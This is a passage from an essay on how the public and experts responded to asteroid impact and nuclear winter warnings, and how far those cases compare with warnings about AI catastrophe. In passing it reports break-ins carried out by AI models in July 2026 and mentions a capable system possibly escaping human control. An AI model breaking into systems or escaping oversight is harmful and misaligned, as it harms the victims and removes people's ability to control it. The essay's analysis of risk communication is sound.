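Attention returned in March 1998, when astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit Earth in 2028 and withdrew the claim the next day. Two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, opened that summer, and one reporter pursued an unfounded theory that the astronomer Brian Marsden had invented the scare to promote one of them. Astronomers lost some credibility, but the false alarm also prompted congressional hearings, and NASA promised to expand its search, which already aimed to find 90% of the kilometre-sized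 objects within ten years. Attitudes changed slowly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*, American astronomers were still complaining of the giggle factor in 2000, and NASA was years behind schedule because it had spent only $2 million a year.

NASA reached its goal around 2011, and by then Congress had told it to look for much smaller objects too. On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Dashboard cameras filmed it, and about 1,500 people were hurt, mostly by broken glass. That October the United Nations made plans for an International Asteroid Warning Network, according to Newsweek (2014). NASA's search budget rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $20 million in the year before Chelyabinsk and $40 million in 2014, so the explosion sped up an increase that had already begun. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft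 into a small asteroid and altered its orbit. In a Pew survey the next year, 60% of Americans said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for the agency.

### Nuclear winter

On 30 October 1983 more than 10 million Americans received *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement whose cover showed the Earth half in shadow and dotted with snow. The main article, *Nuclear Winter*, was by Carl Sagan, the astronomer famous for the television series *Cosmos*. It explained that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could block sunlight, freeze crops and starve people far from any explosion. Sagan (1983) also used this to argue about policy, writing that there were "vastly more nuclear weapons than are needed for any plausible deterrence".

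The journal *Science* published the underlying paper, by Sagan and four colleagues, almost eight weeks later. They calculated that temperatures over land could fall to between −15 °C and −25 °C, and didn't rule out human extinction. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, Sagan contributed little to the science, but the group needed his fame. Three of the others worked at a NASA centre whose director feared annoying the Reagan administration, and Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections.

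As a result, the public associated nuclear winter with Sagan alone and judged the theory by what they thought of him. The columnist William F. Buckley Jr. called him arrogant. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) described him as a "prophet of doom" and the star of a publicity campaign for disarmament. Powell, in a master's thesis on the episode, also thinks Sagan's team put media attention ahead of normal scientific review.

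Sagan took the idea of nuclear winter to a magazine before other scientists could read the paper, but the result wasn't a publicity stunt. Soviet scientists had made the same calculation, and the climate scientist Alan Robock told the radio programme Science Friday that their paper came out a week before the American one with the same result.

The theory of nuclear winter also threatened the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an expensive missile shield programme. If even a modest nuclear exchange could freeze the planet, a shield that let some warheads through would not save the country that owned it. Teller, the best-known champion of SDI, argued against Sagan before Congress. In 1984 a group of hawkish scientists founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which pressed editors to "balance" articles critical of SDI with favourable ones. Smithsonian magazine reports that the institute later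 did the same with climate change, so the argument over nuclear winter helped produce some of the coverage that Boykoff and Boykoff measured.

Later models supported the mechanism but disagreed about how much cooling it would cause. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider included the warming effect of the oceans in their model and found much milder cooling, which others called "nuclear autumn". In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells could disrupt farming in South Asia. Too little of the smoke rose high enough to do so, and he later admitted the mistake. But in 2007 Robock and colleagues found with a modern climate model that smoke from a full-scale nuclear war could cool the world by 7 °C to 8 °C on average, with effects lasting more than a decade. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos calculated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would put far less soot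 into the upper atmosphere than Robock and others had assumed.

Congress asked a National Academies committee to review the evidence on nuclear war's environmental effects. Its report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn, how much smoke they would give off, and how ecosystems and society would be affected. The committee advised researchers to study the range of possible outcomes and concentrate less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate* (2025) reports that scientists remain divided. Sagan's critics were therefore right that he had presented an uncertain result too starkly, but wrong if they dismissed it entirely.

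The public has largely forgotten nuclear winter. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) reports an online poll of 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. Only 3.2% of the British and 7.5% of the Americans had come across nuclear winter in recent media or culture. Half of each sample saw graphics about it before reading a fictional news report of a nuclear attack. Support for nuclear retaliation was 16% lower in the United States and 13% lower in Britain among people who had seen the graphics (CSER, *Opinion Poll Survey*). Ingram's report was not peer reviewed, and the difference might not last, because people answered straight away. Still, a frightening scientific finding can apparently change policy preferences among people who have hardly heard of it.

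### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

| | Climate change | Asteroid impact | Nuclear winter | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible precursors | Rising temperatures and seas | Craters, Jupiter in 1994, Chelyabinsk in 2013 | Cooling after large volcanic eruptions | Break-ins by AI models in July 2026 |
| Expert agreement | Very high on the cause | High on how often impacts occur | High on the mechanism, low on the amount of smoke | Low on how likely it is |
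| Organised opposition | Energy companies and think tanks | Hardly any | Supporters of missile defence | Political committees and parts of the industry |
| People who could gain by warning | Researchers seeking grants | Astronomers and weapons laboratories | Sagan, through fame | AI companies, safety groups and authors |
| Do those who warn build the danger? | No | No, though some wanted to build nuclear deflectors | No | Some do |

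**Visible precursors.** Seeing a comet hit Jupiter and a small asteroid explode over Chelyabinsk made people take asteroids seriously. The break-ins of July 2026 seem to have had a similar effect in Engagious's focus groups. But astronomers can count craters to estimate how much rarer large impacts are than small ones, whereas the hacking of a company gives no comparable way to calculate the risk of human extinction. People can therefore agree on the facts of the break-ins and still disagree about what they foreshadow. Public interest in the Jupiter impact lasted about a year, so campaigners who hope an incident will change policy may have to act quickly.

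The warning against false balance in climate coverage applies only partly to AI. Journalists who set a climate scientist against a contrarian misrepresented a field that largely agreed, but AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction. Coverage of AI is more likely to mislead by quoting one person who expects doom and one who finds the idea absurd, while leaving out the many people who put the chance somewhere in between. Researchers who answered a 2023 survey put it at about 16% on average, and a journalist could report that figure along with the spread of answers.

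Nuclear winter is a closer match to AI than climate change is. Experts disagreed about one early step in the argument, how much smoke would rise, and nobody could run the full experiment. AI experts disagree about whether a system much more capable than people would escape human control. Inkstain's objection also applies to AI, since experts can agree that a model is dangerous and still disagree about whether to pause, regulate or carry on.

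Nobody can yet test whether AI researchers err on the side of least drama, because no extinction forecast has reached its date. Studies could compare their shorter-term forecasts, such as when a model will pass a particular test, with what happened, as earlier studies did with the IPCC's sea level projections.

**Organised opposition.** Climate contrarians were calling global warming a "hoax" by 2003, more than twenty years before Trump said the same of AI risk. The think tanks that Coan and colleagues studied accused scientists of alarmism, much as David Sacks accuses "doomers". In August 2025 investors including the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped to launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Researchers could use Coan and colleagues' method to count the arguments such groups make and see whether they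 attack the evidence or the people giving it.

However, not all critics of AI warnings are the industry's allies. Some of the sharpest are academics who think the companies are exaggerating, and many want stricter regulation of present harms. Even for climate change, people disagree about how much organised campaigns mattered. An essay in the magazine Asterisk disputes the view, popularised by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, that campaigns funded by the fossil-fuel industry were the main obstacle to action.

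Oil companies gained when people doubted climate change, so asking who profits gave listeners a reason to discount the doubters. AI companies may gain from alarm as well as from reassurance, so the same test gives no clear answer about them. The Los Alamos meeting suggests a better test, which is whether people with no stake in a claim can check it. Wood's alarm about small asteroids matched the technology that his colleagues wanted to build, and astronomers with no stake in that technology could show that he was wrong. Outside specialists can check an AI company's claims about a dangerous model in the same way if the company lets them examine it. This is a practical reason to want the independent evaluators that Amodei proposed.

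Some people who warn about AI also build it, unlike climate scientists, who don't sell coal, or Sagan, who didn't make bombs. The closest precedent for Hinton or Coxon is the group of scientists who worked on the atomic bomb and in 1945 founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn about it. None of them was selling bombs at the time. The usual defence of climate scientists against the charge of self-interest therefore covers an academic or a former employee who warns about AI, but not a chief executive who warns about his own product.

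Sagan and Ostro's argument about asteroids is closer to the dispute over AI companies. They pointed out that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. They put the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact in the next century at one in a few thousand, and thought the yearly chance of somebody misusing the technology was probably much higher. Since astronomers would see a dangerous asteroid decades ahead, they argued, people would lose almost nothing by waiting to develop the technology until one was found.

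People who want AI companies to stop make a similar argument, that building a powerful system to make it safe could create the danger it is meant to prevent. Anthropic usually replies that less careful companies would go ahead anyway. That reply would not have applied to asteroids in 1994, because nobody was racing to steer them. So the argument for waiting applies to AI only if governments can make all the leading developers wait together, including those in other countries.
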